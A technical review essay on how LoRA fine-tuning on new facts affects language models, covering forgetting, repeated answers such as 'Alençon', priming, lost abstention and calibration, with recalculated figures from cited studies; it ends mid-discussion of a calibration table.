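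In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They conclude that rank is the dominant factor in forgetting, with a chi-squared statistic of 166.5. That statistic makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether higher rank increases or reduces forgetting, or by how much.

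They also suggest that forgetting is uniform across subjects when the rank $r$ divided by a dimension $d$ is below about 1. Above that value, subjects close to the training data should be affected differently from distant ones. If $d$ is the width of the model's matrices, every ordinary adapter falls in the uniform range, and a medical adapter would damage knowledge of history about as much as knowledge of anatomy. The spillover calculation also supports this, because an adapter with few directions cannot easily change answers to related questions without changing answers to unrelated ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that facts similar to the new ones suffer most, but they tested this only with full fine-tuning, so with a small adapter, distant facts may also be damaged.

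## Why the tuned model repeats a few answers

A model shows answer concentration when it gives a few answers to very many questions. Pletenev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions, with ten prompts each, after it had learned ten new facts through a rank-1 adapter. It answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, 9,393 times, or about 4.5% of some 210,000 answers. These answers must have covered at least 940 different questions. Pletenev and colleagues call answers like this "exploded". They report that the original model's most frequent answer was "Animalia", the scientific name of the animal kingdom, with 661 cases, though this figure may count only correct answers.

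### How much the answers narrow

The table covers the runs without added known facts or paraphrases. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same.

| New facts | Distinct answers | Average uses of each | Standard deviation of uses | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48,136 | 3.72 | 10.96 | 1 in 5,000 |
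| 1 | 48,084 | 4.17 | 13.61 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 10 | 22,804 | 9.22 | 96.52 | 1 in 210 |
| 50 | 37,394 | 5.62 | 38.26 | 1 in 790 |
| 100 | 49,403 | 4.26 | 16.58 | 1 in 3,100 |

Pletenev and colleagues label the spread "variance", but it must be the standard deviation. If the average answer occurs nine times and one occurs 9,393 times, that answer alone brings the variance to more than 3,800. With $U$ distinct answers, an average of $m$ uses and a standard deviation of $s$, the chance of a match is

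$$\frac{1 + s^2/m^2}{U}.$$

At ten facts this is $(1 + 109.6)/22{,}804$, or 0.0049, about 24 times the original value. Alençon contributes about two fifths of it ($0.045^2 \approx 0.0020$), so the model must have repeated other answers heavily too. This assumes the Alençon count belongs to this run. The paper gives a single count for two runs, this one and another that added ten known facts.

The effect is weaker at 50 facts and nearly gone at 100. The model trained on 100 facts gave more distinct answers than the original model, but it still repeated itself slightly more when measured by average uses per answer or by the chance of a match. The tuned models almost never abstained, so they had about 30,000 more answers in which to produce something new. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of the questions, and its count of distinct answers seems to leave those out, since 48,136 answers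 used 3.72 times each come to only 179,000.

The count of distinct answers may also include differences in wording. The original model gave more than two distinct answers per question, although many questions share the same correct answer. *Knowledge Packing*, the question set that the group released for Mistral, has ten answers about the city of an Irish football final, including "Cork, Ireland", "Cork City, Ireland" and "Croke Park, Dublin, Ireland". If the group counted these as different, a model that learned a uniform short style would give fewer distinct answers even if their content varied just as much. But the model trained on 100 facts also learned from short answers and shows no such drop, so style can explain little of the drop in the model trained on ten facts.

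### Testing the entity-bias explanation

Pletenev and colleagues offer two explanations. In the abstract, they attribute the repetition to training data "biased towards certain entities", which leads the model to default to overrepresented answers. In the discussion, they instead attribute it to small training sets in which most of the facts are new. They did not vary either factor separately.

In the ten-fact run, 409 facts went from HighlyKnown to Unknown. The model gave a concentrated answer for 29% of them (about 119), but an answer from the training set for only 4% (about 16). Even if all 16 trained answers were also concentrated ones, about 100 of the lost facts got a repeated answer that the model had not been trained on. These counts suggest that the first explanation is wrong if it means that the model repeats answers that were common in its training data.

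This evidence covers only a small part of the repetition. The 119 facts account for at most 1,190 answers, far fewer than the 9,393 for Alençon alone, and the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining repeated answers were ones the model was trained on. It doesn't list the ten training facts either, so Alençon could be one of their answers. In that case, the model would have given it mostly to questions it couldn't reliably answer before.

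The run with one new fact is harder to reconcile with either explanation. Its training set was the smallest, contained only new knowledge, and was as biased as possible because it had only one answer. Yet the model gave almost as many distinct answers as before. A larger share of new facts also does not always make the problem worse. When the group added one known fact for each of the ten new ones, halving the share of new facts, the standard deviation rose from 97 to 167.

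A small training set with few updates is not enough to cause the problem. A run with one new fact and ten known ones, which would also have made about ten updates, produced 43,766 distinct answers with a standard deviation of only 14. The contrast with the ten-fact run suggests that having several new facts in a small set matters, but each configuration has only one reported result.

A weaker version of the entity-bias explanation remains possible. The training set might over-represent a kind of entity, such as French towns, without containing Alençon itself, and the model would then learn to produce names of that kind. Each of the 390 relations in the test set has 54 questions on average, so the model must have answered Alençon for many relations. The 24 relations that apply to populated places would have about 1,300 questions if they are of average size, which could be enough to account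 for these answers.

If most repeated answers are not in the training file, removing duplicate answers from that file will not reliably prevent the problem, and searching the model's output for trained answers will not reliably detect it. A developer could instead ask the model a few hundred unrelated questions before and after training and compare the most frequent answers. An answer with a 4.5% share would appear about 22 times in 500 questions. The comparison should also include questions the original model got wrong, because some repetition looks like improvement. In the ten-fact run, about 30 of the 111 facts that moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown did so because a repeated answer was correct for those questions.

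The released material does not show where Alençon came from. The code repository, *knowledge packing*, contains the labelled questions, the analysis notebook and adapters from three runs with 50 new facts, but lists no adapter from a ten-fact run. Its example training command specifies ten new facts, one known fact for each and a random seed of 42, so rerunning it could show which facts such a run selects. The batch size is also uncertain. In *Model Card for How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues give 8 for one adapter trained on 3,000 new facts, while the paper gives 16 for all runs. With a batch size of 8, the ten-fact run would have made 20 updates instead of ten.

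### How one text changes answers to unrelated questions

Researchers have better evidence on how a trained word spreads to places where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In their main example, a model learned a text that links the colour vermilion with joy. It then used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

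The group had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 texts, each containing one of twelve keywords. There were three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods, with 110 texts for each keyword. The texts ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words. The researchers taught a model one text at a time, by putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples during other training. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and computed a priming score for the keyword $w$:

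$$S_{prime} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{after}(w \mid c)}{P_{before}(w \mid c)}\right].$$

The average runs over the prompts $c$. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one prompt, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100. A keyword with a high ratio can still have a low probability, so the group also sampled text from the tuned model and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often. In some cases the keyword replaced an answer that the model had previously given with high certainty.

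Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the new text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was above. Repeating the analysis separately for each keyword rules out the possibility that the score's denominator produced this pattern. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and original model, so the denominator is constant and any difference in score comes from the text.

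The link between low keyword probability and priming held for PaLM 2, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts were about a different theme. The link was much weaker when the researchers put the text into the prompt instead of training on it.

Sun and colleagues could not explain why surprising texts cause more priming. One possibility is that the model has to change more to memorize them. In PaLM 2, the priming score rose along with memorization during the first five updates, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not coupled.

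These experiments used ordinary gradient training at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the paper mentions no adapters. The results may still apply to LoRA fine-tuning on new facts, where the model often gives the correct answer a very low probability before training. Priming could therefore explain why trained answers appear as answers to other questions. It explains less well why the model would repeat an answer it was never trained on. Training may contribute to this by raising the probability of the first token of one name, which the model then completes as a different name, but neither study tested this.

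### Two ways to reduce priming

The first method, which Sun and colleagues call "stepping stones", rewrites a text to make its keyword less surprising. One of their texts claims that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version describes the banana as a bright red-orange before naming the colour, so the model can partly predict the keyword. The group tested this on the 48 texts that caused the most priming, four for each keyword. Paraphrasing a text, or adding the consequences of its being true, reduced priming less than stepping stones did.

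The second method changes the weights after training. The group expected the largest weight changes to matter most for learning, and keeping only the top 15% did preserve both memorization and priming. But when they kept a slice of smaller changes instead, priming fell. They therefore reversed the usual pruning by undoing the largest 8% of the changes and keeping the rest. Undoing only 4% had a mild effect.

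| Model | Reduction in priming with rewriting | Reduction with the largest 8% of changes undone |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The models still memorized the new texts with either method. In PaLM 2, undoing the largest changes also did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The rewriting result is good evidence that a keyword's low probability helps cause priming, since rewriting keeps the text's content nearly the same.

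Neither method transfers directly to an adapter trained on short questions and answers. A one-word answer leaves no room for a lead-in, so a developer would have to write longer training answers. To use the second method, a developer could compute $BA$ and set its largest entries to zero, but the result would generally no longer be a product of two small matrices, so the developer would have to store it at full size.

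### A push that applies to every question

An adapter could also favour one answer everywhere if part of its effect is the same for every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this in many cases where a model fine-tuned with LoRA applied what it had learned far outside its training examples. In effect, the adapter added a constant vector to the model's internal activity that steered it towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, without an adapter, had the same result. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reproduced the behaviour of LoRA-tuned models with a single added vector. In both studies, the models learned concepts and behaviours rather than lists of facts.

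A constant push can favour an answer that never appeared in training. Suppose two trained answers have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the adapter always adds their sum, (1, 1). The score of each trained answer then rises by 1. An untrained answer with the vector (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, gains 1.4 because it resembles both. If the ten trained answers included several place names, an untrained town name whose vector lies between theirs could gain more than any of them. It would then replace the original answer on questions where that answer had only a small lead.

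This is a conjecture about Alençon, but it fits the pattern in the table. With one fact, the model can learn the answer quickly, and then little loss remains to drive further changes. Ten facts with different answers keep the loss high for longer, since raising the probability of one answer on every question lowers the probability of the others. A change that favors the same answers on every question cannot produce correct answers to a hundred different questions, so with more facts the adapter's effect has to depend more on the names in the questions. More facts also mean more updates, about 70 at 100 facts, and Palit and colleagues saw old facts collapse and then recover as training continued. Saving the 100-fact model after its first ten updates would show whether it goes through the same collapse.

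A researcher could test for a constant push directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to a model's activity made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this bias. If adding the difference measured for a ten-fact adapter made the model write town names, that would support the explanation.

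The repetition could also come from reduced attention to names, which Dang and colleagues observed under full fine-tuning. A model that ignored the name would give the same answer to every question with the same wording, so each type of question would have its own repeated answer. A constant push would produce the same answer across many types. The spread of Alençon over at least 940 questions fits a constant push better, unless the model also ignored most of the other words.

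### Varying frequency on purpose

The most direct test of the entity-bias explanation would keep the number of new facts fixed and change how often one answer occurs among them. Recent studies ran similar experiments but measured other outcomes. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) varied how often each individual appeared in the training data. Uneven frequencies shortened the initial period in which the model learned no facts about individuals, but after that period the model learned fastest when all individuals were equally common. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies. It compared four training sets of 10,000 examples that differed in the share of facts occurring only once, and in another run repeated 5% of the data ten times at the end of training. It measured false statements and calibration,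 but did not measure repeated answers separately.

Fine-tuning can make a model rely more on frequency in other tasks. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on whether one statement follows from another. Compared with the original models, the fine-tuned ones relied more on frequency patterns in the examples and made more errors when those patterns were weak or misleading. This makes some form of frequency bias plausible, but the task has only a few possible answers, so the result cannot explain why a model would choose one town out of thousands.

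Training data also appears to affect the diversity of longer outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the Olmo 3 language model through the training after pretraining and found that the stage at which outputs became more uniform depended on the data. Models trained on a narrow set of worked reasoning examples lost more diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the instruction-following models lost more during later training on preferences between answers. Preventing the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning did not restore diversity, so the change was in the weights.

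According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review of the method, instruction tuning with LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, but LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. Pletenev and colleagues used a fairly high learning rate and do not report how often answers repeated at lower rates.

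## Why the tuned model stops saying it does not know

Fine-tuning on a handful of facts can stop a model from declining questions it cannot answer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 3,189 of the 21,036 questions in the rank-1 experiment, or 15%. Pletenev and colleagues report that it declined 758 after learning one new fact and none after learning ten.

The original model did not abstain reliably either. Its total of about 179,000 other answers suggests that it declined the same 3,189 questions under all ten test prompts. Those questions would all be Unknown, but they make up only 22% of the 14,373 Unknown facts. On the other 78%, the model gave wrong answers under at least some prompts.

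The table shows how many questions the model declined after each run. The last two columns cover runs that added one or ten known facts for each new fact.

| New facts | No known facts | 1 known per new fact | 10 known per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 816 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | not reported | 1 | 0 |

The model also stopped abstaining entirely when the training set combined ten known facts with a single new one, although training took about as many updates as with the new fact alone. The number of different examples therefore seems to matter more than whether the model already knew the answers.

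The tuned model probably stops saying it does not know because its training data contains no abstentions. Each example is a question followed by a short answer, so training rewards answering whether or not the model has the knowledge. Suppose a question asks for a member of the band Ashes of Ares, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "I", the start of "I couldn't find any information". The training answer is "Matthew Barlow". As in the memory model of interference, a training step lowers the score of a wrong token in proportion to its probability, so the score of "I" falls sharply. The next example raises the score of a different name but lowers that of "I" again. After ten examples, the reductions in the score of "I" have added up, while the changes that favour particular names have partly cancelled.

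This account explains less well why training on known facts has the same effect, because the model would rarely start with "I" on a question it can answer. Those examples may instead teach it to reply to any question with a bare name. Showing the model that format in the prompt does not have the same effect, since the original model still abstained when every test prompt contained four solved examples with short answers.

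### Gains that come from guessing

A tuned model sometimes appears to know more only because it abstains less often. When Pletenev and colleagues asked for the home arena of the Anaheim Storm, the original model replied that it couldn't find any information. The tuned model answered "Anaheim Arena", which counted as correct, but anyone could guess that from the team's name.

In the run with ten new facts, 111 facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. For about 23 of these (21%), the original model had declined to answer. The share was 12% with 50 new facts and 20% with 100. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that such cases account for most of the positive shift after training on one new fact, but this conclusion is based on very few cases. They made up one of four complete gains in the run with the new fact alone, and three of four in the run that added a known fact.

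The declined questions made up about 22% of the Unknown facts, so they would account for about 22% of the gains even if they were no more likely than the others to improve. The shares are therefore not evidence that the model already knew many of the answers it had declined to give.

Most of the new answers were wrong. The positive shift in the ten-fact run was 0.021, or at most about 440 questions. Even if the original model had declined all of them, at least 85% of the 3,189 declined questions would now get a wrong answer under all ten prompts.

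### Imitating the replies to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule for what a tuned model does with a question it cannot answer. According to the rule, it imitates the replies that its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. During training, the model cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar question from what it already knows. It can still lower its loss by learning which replies such questions tend to receive. The best guess that ignores the question is

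$$P_{unf} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the trained reply to question $i$. The solution is to give each reply a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If 70% of them have the reply "I don't know", the guess gives that reply a probability of 0.7.

The group tested the rule with rank-16 LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they trained two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The first model's training questions had correct answers spread evenly over A to D. The second model's unfamiliar training questions had only B or C as correct answers, in equal numbers. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

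For open questions, the group used TriviaQA and counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. They trained three models on the same questions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions, it mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly abstained on unfamiliar ones.
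- With the same number of "I don't know" replies placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The random placement shows that "I don't know" examples must be paired with questions that this particular model cannot answer, so a developer has to test the model before writing them. A file prepared for one model may train another to abstain on questions it can answer.

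Pletenev and colleagues' results partly fit the rule. Their unfamiliar training questions all had names as answers, and the tuned model answered everything with names. But the rule doesn't account for the effect of familiar examples, and adding ten known facts eliminated the last 758 abstentions. Kang and colleagues also started with a pretrained model that had not been trained to abstain, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had. The rule concerns questions that the model could not answer in the first place, and the experiment with invented places is evidence against using it to explain why models forget known facts.

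Kang and colleagues found similar behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and training favours those that earn a higher reward. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. If the chance of being right is $p$, guessing earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

The model guessed when abstaining received the same −3 reward as a wrong answer, since guessing was never worse. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, guessing had a higher expected reward only if $p$, the probability of answering correctly, exceeded 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. Fine-tuning on short answers alone resembles the first case, because nothing in the data gives the model a reason to abstain.

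In longer texts, a model can follow the same rule by inventing details. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar knowledge in instruction data makes a model's replies more informative but less accurate. Kang and colleagues reduced such errors by using a reward model (a second model that scores replies) trained to give unfamiliar claims low scores. With this method, 64% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 47% with ordinary fine-tuning.

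### Training a model to abstain

Researchers were deliberately training models to abstain before these results appeared. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) proposed ways to train a model to say "I don't know" and to measure how well it does so. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method called R-tuning. The developer first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then replaces their answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes on the result. Methods of this kind are called refusal-aware tuning.

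Such training also makes the model decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that accuracy fell by more than a third on two tests, from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches.

The CRaFT paper gives two reasons why it is hard to teach a model when to say "I don't know". First, questions that the model represents in nearly the same way can have opposite training replies, one the answer and the other "I don't know", so the model has trouble learning where the boundary lies. Second, training changes which questions the model can answer while the labels stay the same, so some "I don't know" labels become false. In the paper's trial run, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered well raised the probability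 of the correct answer for 69% of the MMLU questions on which it had been below 0.5. The paper's remedy, CRaFT, leaves out questions on which the model improves in such a trial run. It also gives priority to questions where the model's answers are both wrong and uncertain when assigning "I don't know" labels.

Abstention training has a similar drawback in more recent models. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions before abstention training and 89.3% afterwards, but then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model achieved much of the benefit without training when given the tuned model's prompt template, declining 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempting 75.9% of the answerable ones. The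 comparison is somewhat unfair to the tuned model because it was trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

Whether a tuned model says it does not know can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before a user's question.

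If a developer wants to add facts, R-tuning would replace the new answers with "I don't know", because the model gets those questions wrong before training. The developer has to train the model to abstain on other unfamiliar questions instead, and the model must learn to distinguish these from questions about the new facts.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, mixed a small number of abstention examples into ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They scored abstention as the rate at which the model declined unanswerable questions minus the rate at which it declined answerable ones, so a model that declines both equally often scores zero. The table gives averages over five tests.

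| Training | Difference in abstention (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA only | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| HotpotQA with some abstention examples | 5.7 | 29.2% |
| HotpotQA, then refusal-aware tuning | 33.4 | 27.1% |

Mixing in abstentions made the model much worse at choosing when to abstain. On three of the five tests, its F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions was about 67%, which is what a model that declines everything would get if half of the questions were unanswerable. The model trained on HotpotQA alone scored 32% to 57%, but the mixed model probably scored higher only because it declined nearly every question on those tests. It still answered HotpotQA questions about as well as before, so it seems to have learned to separate the trained task from everything else rather than known facts from unknown ones.

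### Keeping the original model's abstention

A developer can try to preserve the model's existing habit of saying it does not know, instead of teaching abstention again. *Don't Make It Up* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this habit "ignorance awareness" and defines it as the ability to express a lack of knowledge faithfully. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked when Jaime Vasquez, an invented author, recognized his inclination towards writing. It replied that it could not find any information on him. After LoRA fine-tuning on questions about invented business contracts, it answered "1983".

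The group fine-tuned this model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets: 400 questions about the contracts, 4,000 about invented authors, and questions about news from after the models' training. They then asked 187 questions about imaginary things, such as the rules of a sport with a random name. Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted not knowing and referred to the question.

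Full fine-tuning and LoRA with rank 8 both reduced abstention to below 5% after training on the contracts or the news, and to below 20% after training on the authors. R-tuning and two methods designed to limit forgetting did no better. Experience replay, which added one abstention example for every training example, kept abstention at about 80% after training on the contracts but below 50% after training on the authors. The strict scoring may have penalized R-tuning, which trains the model to express uncertainty after its answer, and any model that replied only "I don't know".

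To look for a cause, Shen and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors at the last token of each question, plotting them along the directions in which the vectors for questions about invented subjects varied most. In the original model, the vectors for well-known facts were separate from those for the invented contracts and authors. After training on the contracts, the vectors for the invented authors, which the model had still never seen, overlapped with those for well-known facts. LoRA also produced this overlap. The group concludes that the tuned model no longer separates unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

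Their method, SEAT, limits this change in two ways. It trains only a random subset of the model's original weights and freezes the rest. It also makes copies of the training questions with the names replaced by made-up ones, and penalizes the model for changing its replies to them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{FT} + \gamma\,KL(p_{base}\,\|\,p_{tuned}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts and $\gamma$ was 1 in the experiments. The KL divergence is an average of $\log(p_{base}/p_{tuned})$, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and is zero if the two models agree. Suppose a question names a made-up company, and the original model starts to abstain with probability 0.9 and to answer with probability 0.1. If training reversed these figures, the penalty would be $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. This is a form of self-distillation on questions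 that differ from the new facts only in the name, so the model has to attach each new answer to its own subject.

After training with SEAT, the models abstained on more than 95% of the imaginary questions and still learned the new facts almost perfectly. They also answered about 99% of a set of well-known questions correctly, so they were not declining everything. Both the penalty and sparse training contributed to the abstention rate. When Llama was trained on the contracts, it abstained on 63% of the imaginary questions with the penalty and full fine-tuning, 81% with sparse training alone, and 95% with sparse training and the penalty.

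Sparse training worked best with 80% of the weights frozen, which leaves about 1.6 billion trainable parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. A rank-8 adapter has far fewer, yet it removed nearly all abstention. Training fewer parameters is evidently not enough to preserve abstention, perhaps because the product $BA$ changes every entry of a weight matrix. The ablation combined the penalty with full and sparse fine-tuning but not with LoRA, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would help an adapter.

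### What remains inside the model

Shi and colleagues conclude instead that fine-tuning damages how the model expresses ignorance but leaves the underlying signal in its internal vectors intact. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these vectors, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probe worked well at every layer after LoRA fine-tuning, and probes trained on the original model still worked on the tuned one. Full fine-tuning gave similar results. The model also recovered much of its abstention after only 60 training steps on abstention examples.

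The two findings can both be true. Vectors that overlap along a few plotted directions may still be separable along others, and a probe can use every direction. The test questions also differed. A probe may rely on odd wording in unanswerable questions, which would not help with an ordinary question about an unfamiliar person. Models do seem to have a signal for such cases, since Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question.

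If the signal survives, repair should take little data and computing. Shi and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for abstention but little for the new task. They restored the original values of those that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. With 256 examples and about four minutes of computing, this raised the average difference in abstention from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while HotpotQA accuracy stayed at 30.3%. They did not test whether the repair preserves individual newly learned facts.

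Fine-tuning also affects abstention when a separate probe decides whether to withhold an answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) tested this in models that take images as well as text. With the probe set to lose none of the model's correct answers, the share of correct abstentions fell from 67.9% to 61.9% after the researchers adapted the model to give better answers. With a small loss allowed, the share fell from 80.6% to 74.1%. The researchers advise testing abstention again after any such training.

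Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. This behaviour is different from declining for lack of knowledge, but Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the two partly share an internal direction.

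## What LoRA does to confidence and calibration

Pletenev and colleagues write that a model "becomes more confident" after LoRA fine-tuning on new facts. They infer this from the drop in declined questions and did not measure token probabilities or any other confidence score. A model that declines fewer questions may still assign low probabilities to its new answers, so the drop does not show whether confidence rose or still matches accuracy.

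### Stated confidence after training on new facts

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured calibration more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each. They then gave it questions from TruthfulQA and had it state its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. To score the result they used the Brier score,

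$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence as a fraction and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so lower scores are better. The table gives changes from the original model in points, or hundredths.

| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
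|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Lower learning rate when the loss is high (FINCH) | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Most surprising tokens left out of the loss (STM) | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |

LoRA did no better than full fine-tuning. STM was the only method in the table that nearly preserved the Brier score, but the model learned almost nothing with it.

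The Brier score also gets worse when accuracy falls, so these figures do not show that LoRA made the model more confident. If an answer changes from right to wrong while its confidence stays at $c$, its contribution to the score rises by $c^2 - (1-c)^2 = 2c - 1$. At a confidence of 0.95 this is 0.9, so a loss of 16.4 points in accuracy would add 14.8 points to the Brier score, close to the measured increase of 14.9. If the two columns score the same answers, the tuned model may have kept stating about 95% confidence while getting more answers wrong.

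For FINCH, by contrast, most of the 9.1-point increase in the Brier score must come from confidence scores that match the answers less well than before, because a 2.6-point loss in accuracy would by itself add at most 2.6 points. Preserving a model's accuracy is therefore not enough to preserve its calibration.

Overconfidence about unfamiliar subjects can also arise before any fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* trained transformers on invented biographies and tested them with questions about people who were not in the data. It counts a model as overconfident if its loss is higher than that of a model that knows nothing about the individual. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Putting 0.9 on one birthplace at random and splitting the rest evenly gives an average loss of about 6.8. The models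 began to exceed the no-knowledge loss shortly after they started to learn facts about individuals.

### Whether confidence follows a changed fact

When someone adds facts to a model, the most useful confidence score would drop for questions the model has forgotten and rise for those it has learned. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores do this, using copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. It selected questions that one copy answered correctly and another got wrong, which correspond to the facts that shift during fine-tuning.

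The table gives AUROC values for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA. The agreement score is the total probability of all phrasings of an answer, which repeated sampling would estimate.

| Confidence score | All questions | Changed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier version of the model | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Agreement in the current version | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Stated by a LoRA adapter trained on the current versions | 0.890 | 0.795 |

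Confidence scores copied from an earlier version of the model don't reflect any change in its knowledge, yet they still reach an AUROC of 0.83 on the full set, because questions that were hard for the earlier version tend to remain hard. A developer who compares AUROC before and after adding facts could therefore see a good value both times even if confidence had not responded to the new or forgotten facts. Computing AUROC on only those facts would reveal the problem.

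When the researchers weighted facts gained and facts lost equally, agreement was higher for the correct answer in about 65% of cases, a weak effect given that chance is 50%. The copies differed by far more training than an adapter receives, so the figure may not apply to LoRA.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues also mention a 2025 finding by Hasegawa and others that knowledge editing, which directly changes selected facts in a model, makes the model underconfident as measured by token probability. Changing a model's knowledge can apparently either raise or lower its confidence.

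### LoRA and full fine-tuning on other tasks

Studies of tasks other than learning facts disagree about whether LoRA or full fine-tuning gives better calibration. One of the largest reported differences is in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026). Steele trained RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of the examples came from a collection in which 100 people labelled each pair, often disagreeing considerably. The table shows one run per method. The difference column is average confidence minus accuracy, calculated from the two columns before it.

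| Training | Average confidence | Validation accuracy | Difference | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.76 | 0.541 | 0.22 | 0.152 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.19 | 0.149 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.667 | 0.29 | 0.018 |

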